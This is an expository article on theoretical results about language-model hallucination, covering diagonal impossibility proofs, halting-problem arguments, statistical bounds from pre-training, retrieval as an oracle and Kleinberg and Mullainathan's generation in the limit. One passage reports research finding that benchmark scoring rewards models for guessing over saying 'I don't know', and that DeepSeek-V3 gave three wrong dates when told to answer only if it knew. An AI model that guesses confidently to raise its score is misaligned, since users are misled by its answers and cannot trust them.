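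A companion theorem concerns whether the whole order has a first element, like the natural numbers, or extends without end in both directions, like the integers. Whenever the model answers that there is a first element, the construction places one new string before all the existing strings and one after them. Whenever the model gives the other answer, the construction places both new strings at the end. If the model answers "first element" infinitely often, the order has no first element. If it eventually settles on the other answer, nothing more is added at the front, so the order has a first element. In both cases, the model is wrong infinitely often. The adversary on the missing-number collection also waited for the learner's guess and then made it false.

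### Self-correction and outside help

Xu and colleagues conclude that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. A model that drafts, checks and revises its answer is, as a whole, still a program that takes an input and halts with an answer, so Theorem 3 applies to it. The same holds for a fixed group of models that vote on an answer.

They acknowledge that such methods help with particular tasks and give the example of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that recomputes all the earlier numbers at every step takes exponential time, but one that stores them takes only linear time. A prompt that asks for intermediate steps can lead a model to the faster method. The corollary shows only that prompting cannot remove errors for every f.

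Theorem 3 assumes that the training pairs are the model's only source of information about f. Xu and colleagues therefore exempt systems that have other sources, such as documents retrieved from a knowledge base, external reasoning tools or guardrails that people have set. They consider it an open problem whether models can find the right tools for real tasks, and they want people to verify the output where precision is critical.

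An outside source exempts a model from the theorem only if the source carries information about f itself, as a database would if someone kept it correct for whichever f holds. A calculator whose program is fixed before f is chosen is part of the computable model, so the diagonal construction can contradict the model and the calculator together.

### Predicting computable functions

The mathematics behind these theorems is much older than language models. When f returns only "true" or "false", the training pairs are a labelled enumeration, and Xu and colleagues note that Theorem 3 resembles a result of Gold's. Their version is easier to prove in one respect, because they assume that every state of a model halts. The adversary can therefore run the model to find out what to contradict. In Gold's setting, a learner may guess a program that runs forever on some inputs, so the adversary cannot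 rely on running it.

The second root is a problem that Barzdiņš and Freivald studied in Riga in *On the prediction of general recursive functions* (1972). Balodis, Kucevalovs and Freivalds, in *Frequency prediction of functions*, describe it as a black box with a function f inside. The learner sees f(0), f(1) and so on up to f(n), and has to predict f(n + 1). No program can learn to predict every computable function. Given any program, we can define f so that each new value is the program's prediction plus one. Then f is computable, because the program is, and every prediction is wrong. The proof of Theorem 3 uses the same core argument, but with a table.

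Prediction becomes possible when f comes from a set of functions that a program can list. Podnieks (1977), in *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, credits Barzdiņš and Freivald with a strategy that predicts the n-th function on the list with at most log₂(n) errors. A simpler case shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the learner knows that f is one of eight functions and always predicts the most common value among the remaining candidates. Each error eliminates at least half of them, because the candidates that gave the right value cannot outnumber those that gave the predicted one. After three errors, only f is left. However, Podnieks proved that strategies with the optimal error bound need about 2^(2^(cm)) steps to compute the m-th prediction, for some constant c.

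Xu and colleagues use this older theory to describe what models can learn. For every computably enumerable set of total computable functions, there is a model that reaches a state with no errors for each function in the set. The model can go through a list of the functions and answer with the first one that agrees with all the training pairs so far. The same rule identifies languages from labelled examples. The functions that any single model can learn also all lie inside some computably enumerable set of total computable functions. No such set contains every total computable function, so every model fails to learn some of them.

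There may be no fixed limit on how many errors a model makes before it reaches a perfect state. One example in the paper is the class of functions that return 0 on all but finitely many inputs. A model can answer 0 unless its training pairs include a different value for that input. It is perfect once it has seen all the exceptions, but there may be any finite number of them. This extends the default-"true" model for the missing-number collection to more than one missing number.

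### Tasks that take too long

The diagonal function is artificial, so Xu and colleagues also list ordinary mathematical problems on which models must fail. All the language models they know of answer in polynomial time. If a problem requires more than polynomial time, no such model can be right on every instance, however it is trained.

| Problem | What f returns | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial list | all strings of length m over two characters | exponential, since there are 2ᵐ strings |
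| Presburger arithmetic | whether a statement about natural numbers, addition and order is provable | doubly exponential |
| Subset sum | whether some of m given integers add up to a given number | more than polynomial, if P ≠ NP |
| Boolean satisfiability | whether some choice of true and false for m variables makes a formula true | more than polynomial, if P ≠ NP |

P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that no polynomial-time method solves problems like the last two. Adding layers to a model does not help, because the larger model still runs in polynomial time. However, the bounds concern the hardest instances as m grows, and do not imply that a model must fail on any particular small instance.

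### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested five models on tasks related to the theorems. In the first experiment, a model had to list all the strings of length m over the characters a and b, or over a, b and c. The researchers instructed it to answer directly, not with a script. Each model had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one list contained all the right strings and no others. A list could repeat strings.

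| Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest length passed, two characters (tested to 7) | Longest length passed, three characters (tested to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | 4,096 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3, 70B (compressed to four bits) | 8,000 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16,385 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 8,192 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 128,000 | 6 | 5, but failed with x, y and z |

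No model listed all 128 strings of length 7, although the full list has only 896 characters and would easily fit in every model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The theory does not predict failure at length 7, though Xu and colleagues call the failures consistent with it. A polynomial-time program can easily write out 128 strings, so the errors must have another cause. GPT-4 could list 64 strings over two characters and Llama 2 could list only 4, although Xu and colleagues describe the models as "equally poor".

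The second experiment tested orderings. To prevent the models from reciting familiar facts, the prompt disguised binary numbers by writing b for 0, a for 1 and $ for "is less than". It stated the rules of the relation, including that x$y and y$z imply x$z, and gave examples that covered the numbers from 0 to 8 or from 0 to 16. The model had to judge ten new statements. In one version, both numbers in each statement had appeared in the examples, but never compared with each other. In the other, at least one number was new, and a model could also pass by answering "unknown" to all ten.

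All five models failed every version in all three attempts. In the first version, their answers showed they did not apply the rule that links x, y and z. In the second, they often contradicted themselves, for example answering "unknown" to x$y and "true" to y$x. A model failed if it got even one of the ten statements wrong, so these results do not show how close any model came. The experiment is also not an instance of Theorem 4, which builds a special order against each model. The experiment used the usual order of the numbers in disguise, which a simple program could have learned.

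A third task was to return the first, second or fifth character of a string, which in theory some models can learn to do. After five examples with 16-character strings, every model could return the first character, even from strings of 1,024 characters. Llama 2 could not return the second character. For the fifth, only Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo passed at lengths 16 and 64, and no model passed at length 256 or above. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in the training text or to models falling short of their theoretical abilities. The same explanations could account for the failures on the other two tasks. The experiments show what these five models could do at the time, but provide little evidence for or against the theorems, which hold regardless of any test.

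### The argument from the halting problem

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) use the halting problem to reach a similar conclusion in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*. The halting problem asks whether a given program eventually stops on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Banerjee and colleagues cite a result that transformer-based language models can simulate any Turing machine, and infer that no program can decide in general whether such a model will stop generating. They conclude that a model cannot determine in advance what it will generate, so it can generate anything and therefore can hallucinate. They make similar arguments about retrieving facts, classifying a user's intent and checking the output afterwards.

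The step from unpredictability to error does not hold. A program that adds two numbers is right every time without predicting its own output. Although no general method can predict all programs, it does not follow that any particular program may produce any string. The proof about retrieval has a separate gap. It assumes a program D that decides whether a machine M accepts only the string x, and uses D to decide whether M accepts x at all. If M accepts both x and some other string, D rejects, and the method wrongly concludes that M does not accept x.

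Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their claims with a prompt that asks for a five-word sentence preceded by announcements of how many words are left, with announcements added until no more can be. They point out that the expected response would have to begin at infinity. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models they tried all failed, but any system would, because the task has no finite correct answer.

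*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses the halting problem more directly, as the ground truth, so f takes a program and returns whether it halts. Every computable model must then be wrong on infinitely many programs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, adding a finite table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem. Xu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring f to be computable, since a computable model obviously cannot reproduce an uncomputable function.

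Both routes rely on a diagonal argument. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) describes the argument of Banerjee and colleagues as essentially diagonal, and the proof of Turing's theorem shows why. If a program could always determine whether another program halts, one could write a program X that takes any program p, determines whether p halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. Given its own text, X would halt exactly if it did not halt. X contradicts the predicted answer on the diagonal, as f does in the table of models.

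## What the diagonal proof does not show: replies from 2024 to 2026

Xu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that for every computable model, some computable f defeats it. The proof builds f from that model's answers, so it does not provide a single f that defeats every model. Similarly, every move in rock, paper, scissors loses to some other move, but no single move beats all three. Theorem 1 does give a single f that defeats every model on a list, but the program that computes f is never on that list.

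In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues obtain a single f that defeats every computable model. They apply the construction of Theorem 2 to a sequence of all computable models, which exists because there are countably many. But no program can produce this sequence, and f is not computable. Their theorem therefore concerns questions that no program could answer in general, such as which programs halt. Xu and colleagues covered the more surprising case, in which a program could answer every question correctly but the model cannot learn to.

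Suzuki and colleagues attribute the diagonal results to there being uncountably many possible truths. This explains their own theorem but not Theorem 3, where f is always computable, so the possible truths are countable. A program fails there because it cannot list these truths, although a learner with unlimited computing power could.

### When the number of prompts is finite

The diagonal proof needs a new input for every state of every model. But if there are only N possible prompts, a model that memorises its training pairs is right on every prompt once it has trained on all N, whatever f is.

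The proof of Theorem 1 fails because f contradicts row k of the table on input sₖ, so N inputs are enough to contradict only rows 0 to N − 1. By the pairing formula, model 0 is in row N(N + 3)/2 after training on N pairs. With three inputs, f contradicts rows 0, 1 and 2, but the fully trained model is in row 9.

Real models accept prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and the proof that errors are unavoidable does not apply. This does not provide a practical way to avoid errors, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. Computability theorists routinely ignore limits on length and memory, for instance when they treat a laptop as a machine with unlimited memory. This idealisation is harmless for many purposes, but the proof's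 conclusion depends on it.

### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because real models are weaker than the idealised ones in the theorem and because the formal world is part of the real one. The first reason is sound, since a function that defeats a model with unlimited training also defeats the same model with less. The second is incomplete, because people who use a language model want factually correct answers, and the proof does not show that the function f that defeats their model matches the facts.

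In the missing-number collection, for instance, the f that defeats the default-"true" model is "false" everywhere, which matches none of the candidates.

Letting a user play the adversary can partly close the gap. A user who has the model's program could compute its answers and ask it to learn a function that always contradicts them. A model that is supposed to learn any computable task from examples would fail. Xu and colleagues adopt this narrower reading in their discussion, limiting the claim to models "used as general problem solvers". It does not follow that a model for one subject must make mistakes. For example, some computable model can learn every function computable in polynomial time, because a program can list these functions.

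Their argument from problems that take too long to compute, such as Presburger arithmetic, applies more directly to the real world, because f is then a fixed mathematical problem not designed to defeat a particular model. But the argument covers only hard problems, and models also get simple questions wrong, such as when someone was born.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* acknowledges that the diagonal argument needs a truth outside the listed models, but still describes hallucination as pervasive because it occurs on infinitely many inputs. Infinitely many errors can still be rare. A calculator that failed only on numbers ending in a million zeros would fail on infinitely many inputs, but a user would probably never enter one of them.

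### Infinitely many errors with a small probability

Suzuki and colleagues measure errors by their probability instead of their number. In their setting, each input s has a set of acceptable answers, F₀(s), which is never empty, even for questions that mathematics cannot settle. For example, a model asked whether the continuum hypothesis is true can reply that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it. Users' inputs follow some probability distribution μ, and the model's hallucination probability is the chance that it gives an unacceptable answer to an input drawn from μ.

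They assume that the training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution μ and that every training answer is acceptable. They assume nothing about grammar or meaning, and F₀ need not be computable. Their theorem states that a single training method, given enough examples, brings the hallucination probability below ε with probability at least 1 − ε′, for every F₀, every μ and any tolerances ε and ε′ above zero. The number of examples needed may depend on μ. If one knows in advance how quickly long inputs become rare, the same number suffices for all distributions that fit this knowledge.

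The proof uses a simple method, the Rote Memorizer, which stores its training pairs, repeats the stored answer when an input matches one of them, and otherwise outputs an empty string. It works because finitely many inputs carry almost all the probability, even though infinitely many are possible. A large enough sample will very likely contain all of these inputs except some that are too rare to matter.

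Suppose, for example, that input sᵢ has probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹, so half of all questions are s₀, a quarter are s₁, and so on. The Rote Memorizer trains on 600 random examples. With more than 99% probability, all seven inputs from s₀ to s₆ appear in training. The other inputs have a total probability of 1/128, so the model is wrong on less than 0.8% of users' questions, even if f differs from the model on every input it has not seen. A model that memorised the first twenty inputs and was wrong on the rest would make about one error in a million questions.

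Ordinary questions are spread over far more inputs than this. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ twenty-character strings of letters and spaces, and the number of examples required by the general bound grows exponentially with input length. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a better training method would not help without further assumptions. For any training method and any number m of examples, the hallucination probability averages at least one half for some F₀ and μ. The proof uses more than 2m equally likely inputs with arbitrary answers. The examples cover fewer than half of these inputs, and the method can only guess the answers to the rest.

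Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. This convincingly answers Xu and colleagues, whose theorem puts no lower limit on the probability of an error. But it does not show that anyone could make hallucinations rare with a training set of realistic size, as Suzuki and colleagues accept. They suggest that a useful guarantee would need assumptions about natural language.

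They also argue that engineers already tolerate errors of this kind. Shannon's source coding theorem, a foundation of data compression, allows a code to fail on many messages as long as their total probability is very small. They concede that what is acceptable depends on the application. The average error rate over all users' questions can be very low even if the model is wrong on the few questions where an error would do the most harm.

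### Why pre-training produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the statistics of pre-training. It shows that a pre-trained model can also be used to classify strings as valid or invalid. If the model often misclassifies strings, it must also often generate errors.

They divide a finite set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. The training text comes from a distribution p that contains only valid strings. The model has learned its own distribution p̂, and err is the probability that it produces a string in E. In the judging task, half the strings come from p and the other half are random members of E, all equally likely. The model acts as judge by accepting a string as valid if its probability under p̂ is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of strings in E. If the judge's error rate is err_judge,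 then

err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that p and p̂ give to the strings the judge accepts.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, each of which implies errors in generation. First, it may accept strings in E. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces them at least as often as a random draw from E would. Second, the judge may reject a share r of the training text. The model must then give the rejected strings a total probability of at least r − δ. Each rejected string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the two contributions gives the inequality. The factor 2 appears because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the judging task.

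For birthdays written in a fixed format, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time and δ is zero, the model errs at least 19% of the time.

The term δ measures how far a model is from a simple form of calibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps δ small. Pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to the training text. If the model gave the accepted strings too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its score. After pre-training, a model should therefore have little to gain from such rescaling.

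The inequality leads to a more specific bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays and 20 million of them are singletons, so sr is 20%. With m = 364, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%. A model with δ = 0 therefore errs on about 18% of questions or more. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm with δ = 0 that would err on at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only a million examples, however, the third term would grow to almost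 12% and the guaranteed error rate would fall below 8%.

The singleton rate comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability that the next observation will be new. His estimate is the fraction of observations so far that have occurred only once. If a fifth of the birthday examples are singletons, about a fifth of further birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the training data never gave. A calibrated model still produces dates for these people, and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (circulated in 2023, published in 2024), Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

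Unlike Theorem 3, this bound does not need an adversary who knows the model, because the correct dates are random. It also gives an error rate, which the diagonal proof cannot provide. But it restricts only models with a small δ.

### Models that may decline to answer

It is easy to build a model that makes no errors if it may say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and declines everything else. Their inequality does not rule out such a model, because its δ can be large. They therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have had pre-training but no further training.

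Further training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but many models still guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers attribute much of this guessing to how developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

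"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5.

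Xu and colleagues anticipated the objection that a model can abstain. They agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they allow it to decline any number of questions. But once it answers a question from outside its training data, some function f contradicts the answer. This is correct, even for the calculator. If the calculator gives 11 for "3 + 8", some f assigns 12 to the same question. However, nobody who asks for a sum wants the values of that f. The two claims are compatible because Kalai and colleagues keep the truth fixed, while Xu and colleagues let it vary with the model.

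The answers a model can safely give also depend on which truths are possible. In the missing-number collection with labels, suppose a model repeats the labels it has seen and says "I don't know" about every other number. Once it trains on "5, false", it can answer "true" for all the numbers it has not seen, because no candidate lacks two numbers. It makes no errors on any target in the collection. But if K is "all numbers", it never sees a "false" label, so it can answer only for numbers it has already seen. The argument of Xu and colleagues applies to this model only if f may come from outside the collection.

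A system that declines every input never hallucinates, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines how many inputs an error-free system can be guaranteed to answer correctly. It treats this as a question about separating sets. Two sets with no members in common are computably inseparable if no program that always halts can answer "yes" on every member of one and "no" on every member of the other.

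A standard example shows that a model that always halts and never answers wrongly must decline some questions that have definite answers. The questions concern programs that always answer "yes" or "no", and ask whether a given program answers "no" when it receives its own text. Let D be a model that always halts and is never wrong about these programs, though it may decline to answer. Let D′ be the same program as D, except that it answers "no" whenever D declines. Suppose D is asked about D′. If D answered "yes", D′ would also answer "yes" to its own text, so D would be wrong. If D answered "no", D′ would also answer "no", and D would again be wrong. D must therefore decline, which means that D′ answers "no" and the correct answer was "yes". That answer is the same whichever model is asked, so the objection about quantifiers does not apply.

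### Retrieval as an oracle

Many systems search a collection of documents before they answer, which is called retrieval, and Xu and colleagues exempt these systems from Theorem 3. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, makes the stronger claim that retrieval is an "absolute escape". It models the document collection as an oracle, which in computability theory is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about some function, even one that no program can compute.

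The proof defines the ground truth as the oracle's answers, so a model that passes every question to the oracle and repeats the reply is always right. An ordinary model fails when it is asked about its own output and the oracle's answer contradicts its own. But the theorem states that all ordinary models fail on a single ground truth, which no computable oracle could provide. If a program could compute the oracle's answers, an ordinary model could include that program and make no errors.

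A real document store is finite, and an ordinary program searches it, so the model and the store together are still a computable model. If the store holds correct answers to a million questions, an adversary can choose an f that agrees with those answers and contradicts the combined system on every other input. Retrieval prevents errors on the stored questions, provided the search finds the right entry and the model uses it, but offers no guarantee elsewhere. People can keep adding entries, which gives the system new information about f, but at any moment the store covers only finitely many questions. As with the Rote Memorizer, how much the store helps depends on how many of the questions people actually ask are in it.

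The experiments in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* also fall short of an absolute escape from hallucination. The researchers invented scientific facts that the model, Mistral-7B, could not already know, such as that an element called Aurorium is a superconductor at room temperature, and then asked it 1,000 questions. The model answered about 98.6% correctly with retrieval alone and about 81% after training on the facts without retrieval. When the researchers corrupted 15% of the data in the retrieval store, accuracy with retrieval fell to 76.5%. A combined system, which first retrieved facts and then trained on those that users asked for often, scored about 96.5% with clean data and 92.3% with the corrupted data.

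A mathematical oracle always replies and has no corrupted entries. When a real search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual tests reward guessing there too. Search also does little for errors that do not come from missing facts. In their trials, for example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three.

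## April 2024: correct generation without identifying the language

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, the generator must produce at every step a string of K that the adversary has not yet shown. It therefore can't avoid errors as a model can, by declining every question or repeating stored answers. It sees only positive examples, from which no learner can identify most collections of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in April 2024 that correct generation is still possible, and published the result that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

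They proved that a single algorithm generates in the limit from every countable collection of infinite languages, whatever the target language and the order of the examples. The algorithm accesses the candidate languages only through membership queries, so it can work with grammars, automata or anything else that lets it test whether a string belongs to a language. Every candidate must be infinite, unlike in Gold's setting, because a generator would eventually run out of new strings in a finite language.

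### What all the consistent candidates share

Some infinite collections are easy to generate from. One example is the collection of all arithmetic progressions of integers that either have a first member, such as 7, 10, 13 and so on, or extend infinitely in both directions. No learner can identify this collection, because whenever it decides where K starts, the adversary can show a smaller number. But if the generator has seen 7 and 10, the step of K must divide 3, so K also contains 13, 16, 19 and so on. The generator can output these numbers forever without finding out whether the step is 3 or 1, or whether K contains 4.

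Kleinberg and Mullainathan define the closure of a set of examples S, written ⟨S⟩, as the intersection of all candidates consistent with S. In the example, the closure of {7, 10} is {7, 10, 13, 16, …}. If the adversary next shows 12, the step must divide both 3 and 2, so the closure grows to all integers from 7 upwards. Any string in the closure is safe to output because K is one of the consistent candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to seeing a few points of a hidden convex shape. The points do not determine the shape, but the shape must contain their convex hull.

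The method fails when the closure contains only the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show how easily this happens by changing the candidates. Each candidate is now a progression with a first member, together with an arbitrary finite set of other integers. For any examples S and any integer j not in S, the set made up of S and all the integers above j is a candidate. It contains every example but not j, so j is not in the closure. The closure therefore contains only S.

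A generator can still succeed on the disguised progressions by using a method specific to them. It takes the two largest examples so far, i < j, and outputs the number that continues their spacing, 2j − i. Suppose K consists of 0, 10, 20 and so on, plus 3 and 57. After 3, 57, 10 and 20, the two largest examples are 20 and 57, and the generator wrongly outputs 94. If 60 and 70 appear next, it outputs 80. From then on, the two largest examples are always multiples of 10, and so is the output.

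On the missing-number collection, too, the closure of any finite set of examples is the set itself, because if n has not appeared, "all except n" is consistent with the examples and lacks n. Any new number the generator outputs could therefore be wrong.

### Trying the candidates in order

A more general idea is to treat the first candidate as the target until an example contradicts it, then move to the second, and so on. If the generator ever reached K, it would stay there and make no more mistakes.

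However, like the labelled-example learner without its labels, the generator gets stuck on any earlier candidate that strictly contains K. Suppose K is "all except 5", the list begins with "all numbers", and the generator always outputs the smallest unseen number in its current candidate. If the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, ..., the generator never leaves "all numbers" and outputs 5 from the fourth step on. No small repair can make the method reliably reach K and stay there, because that would solve identification.

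### Critical languages

When one consistent candidate is contained in another, generating from the smaller is safer because every string in it also belongs to the larger. But there may be no smallest consistent candidate. For example, if the collection contains every set of positive integers that omits only finitely many of them, removing another unseen number from any consistent candidate gives a smaller one that is still consistent.

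Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare a candidate only with those before it on the list. They call Lₙ critical at step t if it is consistent with the examples so far and is a subset of every consistent candidate listed before it. This requires only finitely many comparisons. A critical language always exists, because the first consistent candidate on the list has no consistent predecessors to be compared with.

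The proof that this helps has three steps. The first is to show that K eventually becomes critical and remains so. Let k be the first position of K on the list. Only earlier candidates that are consistent but do not contain all of K can prevent K from being critical. Each such candidate lacks some string of K, and it becomes inconsistent when the adversary shows that string, which must happen at a finite step. There are at most k − 1 of these candidates, so after some step t⁺ none remains consistent. Earlier candidates that contain K may remain consistent forever, but they do not stop K from being critical.

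Next, the critical languages at any one step are nested. If Lᵢ and Lⱼ are both critical and i < j, then Lᵢ is a consistent candidate listed before Lⱼ, so Lⱼ must lie inside it. In symbols, if the critical languages have positions n₁ < n₂ < n₃ and so on, then

Lₙ₁ ⊇ Lₙ₂ ⊇ Lₙ₃ ⊇ …

The generator uses these two facts to choose an output. At step t, it finds the critical languages among the first t candidates, takes the last one, and outputs the first string in that language that has not yet appeared. If none of the first t candidates is consistent, it may output anything. Once t is at least as large as both k and t⁺, K is among the critical languages. The last one is then either K or a later language in the nested sequence, which lies inside K, so the output is a new string of K.

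The search is limited to t candidates because the full sequence of critical languages may be infinite, with no last member. As t grows, the search eventually reaches position k without the generator being given k.

Angluin's learner and this generator can both go wrong by guessing a language that strictly contains K. Her learner avoids this by waiting for a candidate's tell-tale, which may not exist. The generator instead moves to smaller and smaller candidates. It may reach a proper subset of K, which would be an error in identification but is acceptable in generation because every string in the subset still belongs to K.

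### The rule on the missing-number collection

Suppose the list is "all", "all except 1", "all except 2" and so on. K is "all except 5", which is sixth on the list, and the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7.

| Step | Number shown | Candidate that joins the search | Is it consistent? | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | all | yes | all | 2 (right) |
| 2 | 2 | all except 1 | no | all | 3 (right) |
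| 3 | 3 | all except 2 | no | all | 4 (right) |
| 4 | 4 | all except 3 | no | all | 5 (wrong) |
| 5 | 6 | all except 4 | no | all | 5 (wrong) |
| 6 | 7 | all except 5 | yes | all except 5 | 8 (right) |

The generator hallucinates at steps 4 and 5, when "all" is the only critical language in its search. At step 6, the search also includes "all except 5", which is critical because it is consistent and lies inside "all", so the generator skips 5. It makes no more mistakes after that, because no later candidate can replace "all except 5". "All except 6" and its successors all contain 5, so they do not lie inside "all except 5".

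The generator settles on K for this target, but it does not always do so. Suppose K is "all", and the adversary uses the strategy that defeats every identifier, holding back 1 for a while, then 10, then 25 and so on. While 10 is missing, "all except 10" becomes the last critical language. When 10 appears, the generator must drop that language, and it later adopts "all except 25". It switches languages infinitely often and never identifies K, but every number it outputs is correct because K contains every number.

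This collection is easy to generate from. A learner that always outputs one more than the largest number shown also succeeds, and a learner that never repeats an output makes at most one mistake, since only one number can be missing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that a small change to their rule prevents repetitions. With that change, it would output 7 instead of a second 5 at step 5. The general rule has the advantage of using no facts about numbers, so it would work equally well on the disguised progressions or the context-free languages without anyone first finding a special trick.

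### From containment to membership queries

Applying the rule requires knowing whether one candidate language is contained in another. Membership queries cannot settle this directly, because each query tests a single string and the languages are infinite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by comparing finite parts of the languages.

Given a fixed ordering of all possible strings, Lᵢ[m] is the set of strings among the first m that belong to Lᵢ. Checking whether Lᵢ[m] is contained in Lⱼ[m] takes at most 2m queries. A consistent candidate Lᵢ looks critical up to m if Lᵢ[m] is contained in Lⱼ[m] for every consistent candidate Lⱼ that comes before it.

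At each step t, the algorithm starts with an m large enough that the first m strings include all the examples so far. It finds the last of the first t candidates that looks critical up to m. If this candidate contains an unseen string among the first m strings, the algorithm outputs the earliest such string. Otherwise it increases m by one and repeats the search.

This search always ends. As m grows, a candidate that looked critical may turn out not to be, and once ruled out it stays ruled out. The algorithm can therefore only move to earlier candidates, at most t − 1 times. After its last move, it searches a single infinite language, which must contain an unseen string.

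The output is also correct from some step on, even though the algorithm never confirms that one whole language lies inside another. Once K is truly critical, it looks critical up to every m. Because the candidates that look critical are nested up to m, all strings up to m in the last such candidate belong to K. Its later strings may lie outside K, but the algorithm outputs only a string it has already reached.

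In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, the adversary has shown strings 2, 5, 8, 10 and 12 after five steps. Based on the strings up to 12, the fifth candidate language seems to lie inside the third, so the algorithm looks for a new string in the fifth. It then finds that string 14 is in the fifth candidate but not the third, so it returns to the third and outputs string 15.

On the missing-number collection, the algorithm with membership queries gives the same six outputs as the original rule.

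### A fixed number of examples for finite collections

The main theorem gives no bound on when the errors stop. For finite collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a stronger result. After a fixed number of distinct examples, which depends only on the collection, the generator can produce new strings of K forever without seeing any more examples.

The proof uses the closure of the examples, which is the intersection of all the candidates that contain them. A finite collection of candidates has only finitely many possible intersections, so there is a largest size, m*, among those that are finite. After m* + 1 distinct examples, the closure contains more than m* strings, so it must be infinite, and the generator can keep producing new strings from it forever. If every intersection is infinite, the generator needs no examples.

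For example, a collection might have three languages, where A contains the numbers 1 to 10 and every even number above 10, B contains 1 to 10 and every odd number above 10, and C contains all the positive integers. The intersection of A and B has ten members, and so does the intersection of all three. The other intersections are infinite, so m* is 10 and eleven examples are enough. If the adversary shows 1 to 10 and then 12, only A and C are consistent, and the generator can output 14, 16, 18 and so on.

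A learner that had to identify K would still be unable to tell whether K is A or C, for the same reason that no fixed number of examples distinguishes "all strings" from "strings of even length".

Ten examples would not be enough for generation either. If they are the numbers 1 to 10, the adversary can choose K to be B when the generator outputs an even number, and A when it outputs an odd one. *Language Generation: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that m* + 1 is always the smallest number of examples that is enough.

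This number can be enormous. For three regular languages over two symbols, each with an automaton of at most ten states, the general guarantee from Arenas and colleagues requires 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, a number with 302 digits. They also construct collections that need almost as many examples as bounds of this kind allow. For pairs of context-free grammars, no program can compute a sufficient number of examples in every case. A guarantee for finite collections can therefore be useless in practice even when the candidates are simple, although the worst collections may not resemble the ones people care about.

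### Infinite collections and the order of the examples

For some infinite collections, too, a generator can succeed after a fixed number of examples. For the undisguised arithmetic progressions, that number is two. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, call success after a fixed number of examples uniform generation, and show that it is possible exactly when a collection's closure dimension is finite. The closure dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that has a finite closure.

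The closure dimension of the missing-number collection is infinite, because every finite set of examples is its own closure. We can also see directly that no fixed number of examples is enough. Suppose a generator were always right after a thousand examples. The adversary could show it a thousand numbers, wait for its output n, and then declare that K is "all except n", so that n is wrong.

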